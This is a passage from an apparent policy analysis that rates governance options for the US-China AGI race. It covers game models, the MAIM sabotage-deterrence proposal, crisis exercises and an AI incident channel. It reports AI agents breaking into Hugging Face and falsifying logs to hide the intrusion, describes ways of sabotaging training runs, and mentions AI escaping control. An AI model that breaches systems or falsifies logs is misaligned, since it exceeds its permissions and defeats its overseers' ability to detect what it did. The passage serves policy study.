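| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold both countries race, and between the two thresholds they are in the stag hunt.

A lead can make the country that is behind race when two equal countries could both keep to a pause. If one country in the first case has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds on the same scale, it wins 88% of the time when both race or both pause. When the harm C is 2, two equal countries could keep to a mutual pause, but here the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The follower would join the pause only if C exceeded about 3.6.

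This result depends heavily on what the paper means by a pause. In its model, someone still wins after a mutual pause, safely and with the same odds as before, so a pause preserves the ranking. A halt that stopped both countries for decades would have different payoffs. The paper also assumes pausing is perfectly safe. It has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes the American executive order that Trump later revoked. The paper is most useful for showing which beliefs would have to change.

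### Would the first state to reach AGI dominate the rest?

The results of all these models depend on how large the winner's advantage is. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's 2025 collection on the AGI race, argues that people exaggerate this advantage. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive a first attack can destroy its enemy's cities without defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects such a state to be secure against a rival that AGI has made richer and stronger, too.

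The leading state could escape this vulnerability only with a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, using a system that nobody could test under real conditions. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. A real attack could tolerate some failures, but the target can also add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. An enemy could get around missile defences by smuggling in a bomb or sending one underwater, and Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

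Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis. AI makes such worries harder to settle because nobody can count it like missiles or measure its capabilities accurately. Fearon concedes that countermeasures could involve a costly and dangerous arms race. He also accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that is less than vital to a nuclear opponent, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. This is a large exception because Taiwan is among the most likely causes of a war between the United States and China.

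Fearon is persuasive about conquest. If he is right, B is much higher than advocates of racing suppose, at least for a state with secure nuclear forces. His argument doesn't cover the risk of losing control of AI, on which he says he has no considered view. It can calm the race only if governments believe it, so any option that visibly protects both sides' ability to retaliate has some value.

### Ambiguity or speed

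If beliefs matter this much, a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI could itself be dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that this period, more than the arrival of AGI, is the main danger, because states that cannot see each other's progress assume the worst. She therefore thinks that fast and fairly transparent development could be safer than slow, secret development. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret a move. They could keep their own systems and share only standards for testing assumptions and reporting results.

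Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because competition leads developers to neglect safety and the balance between rivals could change within weeks or months. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of work on strategic concepts, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces, and an AI race might leave no time for such work.

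Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On Kreps's timetable, governments could still have a decade to adapt even if development sped up. She also assumes that important governments and companies can observe each other's test results, computing power and other signs of progress. But competition gives them a reason to hide these things. Kreps partly acknowledges this when she says that a state that opens up alone may be at a disadvantage.

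Her historical example doesn't fully support her either. She points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other. But that uncertainty continued after both sides had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, 13 years before the Cuban crisis.

Kreps is right that secrecy is destabilising, but it doesn't follow that faster development would restore stability. In the repeated game, a lower chance of AGI in each round makes restraint easier because the players have more time to notice a breach and respond. Slow, visible development is best for stability, and a fast, secret race is worst. An analyst should credit an option separately for transparency and for slowing the race, since some options provide only one.

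### Why would the country in second place accept a freeze?

A freeze at current levels would require the trailing country to accept a permanent disadvantage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal on those terms, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and to give up that threat in exchange for a pace that binds both countries. History may make Beijing even more suspicious. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls mentioning American-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

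Chips are the most obvious means of throttling. Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's H200 was about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. He recommended selling limited numbers and using each shipment as leverage. Trump seemed to have approved the sales without getting anything from China in return.

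Such a threat works only if it is conditional. A restriction penalizes racing if it begins when China refuses restraint and ends when China accepts it. A permanent restriction only widens the gap, and in the moratorium model a wider gap makes the follower less willing to pause. The harm that the follower had to fear before it would pause rose from 1.6 when the two sides were equal to 3.6 under the 0.2 lead.

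Recent American policy does not fit the conditional version well. Shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, his administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as designed to avoid antagonising China too much, and expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defence bill. Controls written into law would be harder for a president to trade away.

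The naval treaty of 1922 shows that a state may accept second place for a time if it gets something in return. Japan agreed to limit its tonnage in large warships to about three-fifths of what the United States and Britain were each allowed. In return, they agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home. But Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An AI agreement could instead set a common ceiling somewhat above the leader's present level, so the follower could catch up without breaking the rules. China would find that much easier to accept than a freeze, but the United States would find it much harder.

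### How a leader can make restraint believable

Unilateral restraint may set the leader back less than it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. They learn from American models, published methods and proven shortcuts. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind without this help. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates of something nobody has tried, and they would change if China found its own way to advance.

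However, delaying release is the easiest form of restraint and also the least convincing, because a company may keep improving its models internally, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Beijing would then see fewer products while American capability continued to grow out of sight, which is close to the ambiguity that worries Kreps. A signal is more persuasive if sending it would set back a country that was secretly racing.

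Brundage suggests starting with advance notice of major releases, visits to research facilities, joint research on safety and contacts between safety teams. These measures are easy to agree on, but a country that meant to cheat would give up little by complying with them. His stronger proposal is to account for the use of enough of a country's computing power that the unexplained remainder is acceptably small. That remainder would have to be very small. If a country had a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and accounted for 90% of their use, the other 10% could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than 60 times the training compute of GPT-4.

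He would also make access to advanced chips depend on compliance, with a range of penalties and clear triggers for each. Rewards could include early access to the commercial benefits of AI. Such rewards raise B in the model. A leader who wants to be believed should probably combine them with a limited, visible restriction on its own training, set a date for review, and extend the restriction only if the rival responds. This would initially risk a few months of the lead instead of all of it. A rival who expects the review to end the arrangement would not be satisfied, so renewal should be the default.

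### How the six options compare

The ratings for this criterion depend on whether one side's building pushes the other to build more, and whether a side that cheated could gain a useful lead before anyone noticed.

| Option | If it works as supporters expect | With ordinary delay, error and cheating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Fair | Poor | Medium |
| National project | Poor until one side has won | Poor | Medium |
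| Threatened sabotage | Fair | Poor | Low |
| Controls on spread | Fair | Poor | Medium |
| Verified limits | Good | Poor if one side cheats undetected | Low |
| Riding out | Fair | Fair | Medium |

Current rules barely change the incentives to race. Audits may reduce the danger of haste, but the accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, limit speed or make coming second more tolerable. It does give a rival less reason to accelerate than a national project would, because it involves no declared bid for dominance.

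A national project does worst because it tries to increase what the winner gains and to reduce the follower's chance of being first. Both also increase the rival's reward for moving quickly. Supporters can reply that China will race whatever the United States does, in which case the project adds less to the problem. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the project could start the race it was meant to win. Winning might eventually end the competition, but only if the rival did not catch up or attack first.

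The threat of sabotage could discourage states from racing by convincing each of them that nobody will be allowed to win. But it also gives them a reason to hide their projects, spread them out and build spare capacity, which looks to a rival like preparation for a breakout. In Root's model, mutual sabotage can become the norm even when both sides would prefer to cooperate.

The effect of controls on spread depends on whom they target. Rules that keep dangerous models from terrorists need not affect the balance between major powers much. Denying chips or models to the other major power does affect that balance, because it makes second place worse and encourages the follower to build its own supply. MacCarthy (2026), in Tech Policy Press, describes both governments moving to restrict their most capable models because each fears the other will use them for attack. If that continues, the follower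 will find it harder to learn from the leader, and falling behind will look more dangerous. Controls deserve their "fair" rating only when used as a penalty that ends once the rival accepts restraint.

Verified limits could do the most for stability because they can change several incentives at once. They can slow the race, reveal cheating while there is still time to respond, and share benefits with the follower. A halt that only locked in the current ranking would lose much of this benefit. A joint project would keep more of it if China were included, but would otherwise rate nearly the same as a national project. Confidence in the rating for verified limits is low because the current means of checking compliance are weak.

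Riding out a rival's lead reduces what a state loses by coming second, and the state can start without anyone's agreement. If resilience raised the value of second place from 40 to 70 for one country, its gain from joining a race would fall from 18 to 9. That may not stop it from racing, and it doesn't change the rival's incentives unless the rival takes similar measures. Some defences could also look like preparation for attack, as Reagan's missile shield did to Moscow. Protecting nuclear forces, repairing software and backing up essential services are safer choices because they limit the harm from a rival's lead and pose little threat to the rival.

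Faster progress would weaken the last two options. If AGI could arrive within a year or two, negotiators might not have time to build a system for checking compliance, and a state might not finish strengthening its defences. But half-finished defences still offer some protection, whereas an incomplete system for checking compliance could leave the side that keeps its word exposed. A government that expects rapid progress should therefore start strengthening its defences at once and continue to negotiate limits, beginning with those that existing methods can check.

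## Judge how the option behaves in a crisis

A state that fears losing the race to AGI can try to stop its rival instead of speeding up its own work, and some governance options make that more tempting than others. The analyst also has to ask whether, under each option, two governments could clear up an accident before one of them mistook it for an attack.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A simple condition shows when a state that fears falling behind would attack:

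s × q × L > c + r × H

Here s is the chance that the attack works, q is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, and L is what the attacker would lose from that lead. On the other side, c is what the attacker would lose directly by attacking, r is the chance that the attack escalates into a wider conflict, and H is the harm from that conflict.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5, L is 100, c is 1, r is 0.1 and H is 200. If the government puts q at 0.3, the left side is 15 and the right side is 21, so the government holds back. If it puts q at 0.5, the left side rises to 25 and the government attacks. The tipping point is 0.42. An alarming intelligence report or a company's boast to its investors could cause the whole change in the estimate, even if the rival had made no progress.

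An attack "works" only if it prevents the rival's lead. If the rival could rebuild in time after half of the otherwise successful strikes, s would fall to 0.25, and the attack would be worthwhile only if q were above 84%. A quiet cyberattack lowers this threshold. If it has only a 20% chance of working but a 1% chance of escalating, the right side is 3, and the attack is worthwhile once q passes 15%.

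History fits this pattern. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, did damage Iran's enrichment plant. Karl Mueller also points out, in the Perry World House collection on the AGI race, that leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large, so the condition probably exaggerates the appeal of open attacks more than that of secret ones.

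### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the temptation to attack can keep the peace. If one state bids for dominance, its rivals face a threat to their survival whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it. They will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start. The paper arranges the possible attacks on a ladder:

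- espionage against a developer's messages, phones, staff and buildings
- covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers quietly degrade a training run or make chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power
- physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

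Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that no state could reliably protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A buried one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. For these reasons they call MAIM the default situation rather than a policy somebody has to adopt.

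States would still have to maintain this form of deterrence, as they did nuclear deterrence. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty so that each would stay vulnerable, and the paper recommends a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large data centres. States should make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that a rival doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities and develop better cyberattacks, so that nobody needs to use missiles. They should keep AI chips away from extremists and rogue governments, because deterrence works only on rational opponents. They should also accept inspections, so that a rival can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. Eventually, AI systems might inspect the code on site and report only whether it complies.

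Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and discourages reckless projects. They say states need only recognise the situation they are in, without lengthy treaty negotiations. But maintaining the stalemate would require a ban on fortification and a system of inspections, and states would have to negotiate both. They don't want the stalemate to last for decades, and hope that states eager for AI's benefits will accept inspections to avoid sabotage.

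MAIM is designed to keep s high on both sides. If s is 0.9 and the other values are as before, an attack is worthwhile once q passes 23%. In theory, nobody will start a project that would push q that high. Peace then depends on each government's estimate of its rival's progress, which is the hardest number in the condition to get right.

### The objections and the replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised the idea in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr later summarised their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The original MAIM paper anticipated many of their criticisms, and Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since responded to critics.

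The three see no obvious point at which to attack, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The MAIM paper concedes part of this. It lists defining the thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no final solution, and relies on inspections to supply the missing facts. It also singles out AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves as especially dangerous. That could serve as a red line, but a laboratory that automates one task after another may never reach a clear moment when it crosses it. The ladder doesn't solve this, because it ranks the attacks without specifying which projects would provoke them.

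The critics also doubt that an attack would work, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. For illustration, if an attacker had an independent 90% chance of disabling each site, it would have a 35% chance of disabling all of ten sites and about a 0.5% chance of disabling all of fifty. The paper's answer is that saboteurs do not need to hit every building, because an insider or a flaw in common software can spoil a training run, and satellites can find undeclared data centres. This is convincing for one enormous project, but less so for a developer that spreads its training across many ordinary sites. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to block the attack. If governments believe that, the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to develop superintelligence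 faster.

Secrecy causes a different problem, which is that developers can mistake sabotage for accidents and accidents for sabotage. The paper favours attacks that leave few traces, and notes that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But a developer who blames a failed run on a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Mistaking a real bug for an attack is more dangerous, and can easily happen once everyone expects sabotage. The paper responds that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge even when a particular attack is secret. This preserves the general threat but makes every unexplained failure suspicious. In its discussion of terrorism, the paper warns that untraceable attacks increase the risk of escalation between great powers.

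The most serious objection is that MAIM would cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by relying on a standing threat to strike first instead of each side's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence without replacing it, and that a clear escalation ladder and a preference for cyberattacks would keep a clash small. They also compare MAIM with an open race for superintelligence, which they expect to end in extreme escalation.

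They have a point, because states can sabotage each other whether or not anyone endorses a doctrine about it. But the paper overlooks that making sabotage safer also makes it more attractive. If a clear escalation ladder halved r to 0.05, the right side of the condition would fall from 21 to 11, and an attack would be worthwhile once q passed 22% instead of 42%.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

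Mueller's chapter for Perry World House is broader than MAIM, since threats are only one of the three ways he describes to avert a preventive attack. The first is to protect the target with active defences, concealment, hardened buildings and networks, and spare capacity. The second is to threaten the attacker with retaliation. The third is to reassure the attacker by making the outcome without an attack more acceptable to it. Each affects a different part of the attack condition.

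| What the defender does | Invented change | The attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 42% |
| Protects: spreads its AI over more sites | s falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | No value is high enough |
| Threatens: makes retaliation more credible | r rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 82% |
| Reassures: makes its lead less costly to the rival | L falls from 100 to 50 | 84% |

Protection looks best in the table, but the defender pays for most of it in advance, and it may slow the defender's own AI work. It also has to be thorough, because an attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller's version of this approach includes striking the rival's means of attack before it can use them, which would also be a preventive attack with the same dangers.

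Threats cost less up front but have to be believable. Nuclear and conventional forces probably deter a large missile strike on American or Chinese data centres, but nobody expects a nuclear response to a corrupted training run. A defender could announce exactly what it will punish, but an opponent could then safely do anything just short of that. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it has less to lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr compare the exchange to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, although an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to be worthwhile.

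Reassurance is meant to reduce a rival's motive to attack. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel the same. Ways to reassure a rival range from joint development to openness about a project's aims. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. But reputations change slowly, and if a government races hard while promising to be kind, others will judge it by its racing rather than its promises.

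The approaches interfere with each other. A state can't protect itself as well as possible and also leave itself vulnerable to show that it means no harm. Suppose that exposing its data centres halves L to 50 but raises s to 0.8. The attack is then worthwhile when q is above about 53%, so the state loses most of what reassurance alone would have gained. Sharing technology eases suspicion but makes the rival better at attacking, and forces that can punish an attacker can also start a war. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other approaches, namely most forms of resilience and a better ability to trace secret attacks. Better tracing would help every option.

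He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That restraint would directly lower a rival's estimates of q and L. But he admits that the US government has little influence on this compared with companies that attract investment by making big promises about AGI.

China may prefer to follow closely and copy what works rather than attack, expecting to apply AI better than the Americans do. Espionage would then be more useful to Beijing than sabotage, which would destroy what it hoped to copy. If so, a government that prepares mainly for a Chinese strike may provoke a fear that doesn't yet exist.

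### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress and about accidents, and would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its AI industry and its society able to survive an attack and retaliate.

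The proposal rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a scientific advance and its practical use. Because no single moment would then offer complete dominance, none would justify a desperate attack. He expects a series of separate dangers instead, such as a new pathogen, an attack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing the other country's data centres would remedy none of these. As evidence, he observes that neither government behaves as if a decisive moment were approaching. Most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

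Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that automated research could compress a decade of progress into a year. If they are right, q could jump before resilience is in place, and a promise not to attack would be of little use. Mazarr accepts that a single sharp threshold could change leaders' minds, though he thinks his strategy would still soften the shock somewhat.

His proposal also conflicts with itself, because he wants transparency but also wants each side to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry. A rival that believed in MAIM would see the dispersal as preparation for a breakout. This conflict is easier to manage than the one in MAIM, because a government can back up power supplies and repair software openly. It should do those things first and leave concealment until last.

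Resilience lowers the chance that an attack succeeds even if Mazarr's forecast is wrong. MAIM can fail because one government misjudges another, so Mazarr's approach is safer to prepare for.

### How officials behaved in simulated crises

Nobody has yet fought over AGI, so exercises are some of the only evidence of how officials might respond. RAND's "Day After" exercises last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They discuss the crisis over two turns, and it usually gets worse in the second. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

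The six exercises already described, about a crash AGI programme in China, bear directly on the attack condition. Participants' beliefs about the advantage of being first determined how seriously they took measures that might undermine crisis stability, according to Predd and colleagues. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether that advantage would last. This fits the arithmetic, in which the decision depends on q and L.

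*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise, run four times starting in spring 2025, that tests what happens when nobody knows who attacked. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupts water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

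In the first turn, participants considered incompatible responses to the attack. If China had done it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a coalition. If an AI system had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards aggressive action. They settled on measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and plans to disable dangerous robots.

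Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in those four runs, and analysts filled the other 33. All of them played Americans, and the exercise designers scripted China's behaviour, so the results can't show how two governments would react to each other. A joint exercise with Chinese officials would be more informative than another dozen American ones. The finding about attribution is still believable, because it doesn't depend on what China would do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

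Real incidents have already come close to this scenario. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its software or Washington had ordered the intrusion.

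### Can Washington and Beijing talk in time?

The first official U.S.-China talks on AI risk, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the U.S. national security advisor, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap.

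In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but that would be a broader commitment. An AI system that warned of incoming missiles would leave the decision to a person but could heavily influence it. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance, but the pledge is still worth having because both governments have their own reasons to keep it.

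In November 2026 Trump and Xi extended the idea to other weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. For now, each side can define "major" and "involved" as it likes. The VOA article also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who wants clear limits on which decisions people must make, since commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendation.

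The incident channel could do more. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed at the end of Xi's state visit that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round in November. Bessent said in November that either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

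Most details of how the US-China channel for AI incidents would work are missing. The White House announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a warning, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

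The sources up to 24 November don't establish whether the promised exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published on the 24th, describes it as upcoming. Until there is an official account, an analyst should count the exchange only as scheduled.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. A likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or networks in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly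 if an incident involves nuclear command systems.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Officers on duty knew what kind of event required a call. An AI agreement could specify which events require notification just as precisely, starting with an agent that enters a government network or a developer that loses track of a model.

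A line also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too, though neither side cancelled the presidents' November meeting over the new rule on overseas data centres. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Regular drills would be a fair test of his suspicion and would give the analyst response times to record. On present evidence, it is unknown whether the two sides could clear up an incident quickly.

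### Rating the six options

The channel would help under every option, so the ratings depend mainly on what a state could gain by striking first and on whether it expects to be helpless after some date.

| Option | If it works as supporters expect | With ordinary delay, error and cheating | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Fair | Fair | Medium | Many sites and owners, and no declared bid for dominance |
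| National project | Poor until one side has won | Poor | Medium | A visible target and an announced aim of winning |
| Threatened sabotage | Fair | Poor | Low | Peace depends on guesses about a rival's progress |
| Controls on spread | Fair | Poor | Medium | Fewer dangerous third parties, but a follower with less to lose |
| Verified limits | Good | Poor | Low | A written red line, if inspectors can settle accusations |
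| Riding out | Good | Fair | Medium | An attack gains little, and nobody has to threaten one |

Present rules do better in a crisis than in the arms race. Several companies own American frontier AI and run it at many sites, so no single strike would stop it. But any of those companies can announce a breakthrough and alarm Beijing before the government knows whether the claim is true.

A national project raises almost every value on the attacker's side of the condition. It raises s by gathering chips and researchers in a few places, and its declared purpose raises q and L. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a facility as easy for satellites to see and exposed to pre-emptive attack. Supporters can answer that a state would guard it far better than a company could. That is probably true of theft and hacking, but much less so of missiles. The danger would remain even if the project succeeded,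 because Burdette and Demelash find that a state is relatively more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI.

Threatened sabotage rates no better than "fair", even in the version its supporters propose. Suppose a crisis breaks out over Taiwan while nobody is bidding for dominance. Each side would already have agents and malicious code inside the other's data centres, and would know that the other might use its own first.

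Controls on the spread of advanced AI help in a crisis by keeping it away from groups that might launch an attack for which others would be blamed. But controls aimed at a major power can give it a reason to attack before it falls further behind. A country that can't buy advanced chips made in Taiwan also loses less if a war stops their production. Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few of the chips it could still license and was probably many years behind in making its own. If Chinese leaders agree, they may expect their position to get worse the longer they wait.

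A halt would supply the red line that MAIM lacks. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also relies on a threat of sabotage, because its last enforcement step is to disrupt the offending project. But that threat is tied to a written limit, and inspections, diplomacy and sanctions would come first. The danger is a false accusation that inspectors can't resolve. A fixed expiry date would also do harm in a crisis, and a joint project that excluded China would be an even more valuable target than a national one.

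Riding out lowers both s and L without threatening anyone, but it can't reassure a rival that believes AGI will bring sudden and total dominance. It also takes years to put in place.

These ratings depend most on how soon AGI seems likely to arrive. If it seems a decade away, q stays low, and even the worst options may never face a serious test. If it seems a year away, q could rise in every capital at once, before anyone has set up the inspections, run the drills or built the spare data centres. Sabotage needs much less preparation, since intelligence services already have many of the tools. Governments that never chose MAIM could therefore end up practising it without the agreed escalation ladder and inspections that its designers thought it needed.

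## Judge what the option leaves a state able to do and defend

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Security teams that used the models to find flaws in their own software lost access to them that evening. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and hospitals kept their backups.

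This criterion therefore needs three ratings before it gets an overall one:

- freedom to develop: what AI a state and its companies may build
- use for defence: whether the people who protect networks and services can get the AI they need
- ability to absorb a blow: how well the state keeps working after an attack or accident, and how fast it recovers

An option can strengthen one of a state's abilities and weaken another. A national project speeds up development but may concentrate it in a few buildings that an enemy can attack. A halt ends frontier development but can let defenders keep the models they already have.

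### Attack and defence in software

The balance between attack and defence compares the resources needed to do damage with those needed to prevent it. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat cyber security as one of four military competitions that AI could change. The others are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, and centralised against decentralised command. A state could gain in one and lose in another, so cyber results shouldn't be used to judge the whole balance, even though they are the easiest to measure.

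An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get users to install it. AI speeds up the search for both, while people still do much of the confirming and installing. If both sides can find the same flaw with the same kind of model, the period of exposure is roughly

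D − A − H

where D is the number of days the defender needs from discovery to an installed fix, A is the number the attacker needs from discovery to a working exploit, and H is the defender's head start. In a made-up example, D is 90, A is 40 and there is no head start, so users are exposed for 50 days. AI that cuts A to 5 raises the exposure to 85 days. A head start of 60 days brings it down to 25. But if a flood of reports doubles the time that fixes take, the exposure rises to 115 days despite the head start.

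A recent flaw in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, shows how slow the last steps of delivering a fix can be. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that developers fixed the flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still listed as vulnerable on 31 October. By early November a researcher had noticed strangers scanning the internet for what looked like exposed machines.

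Finding such flaws has also become cheap. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux and got 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 each. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has paid $20,000 for one. An attacker still needs a way in, because these exploits turn limited access into full control. Other contributors fixed more than 100 flaws of the same type during the ten-day scan, so many more probably remain.

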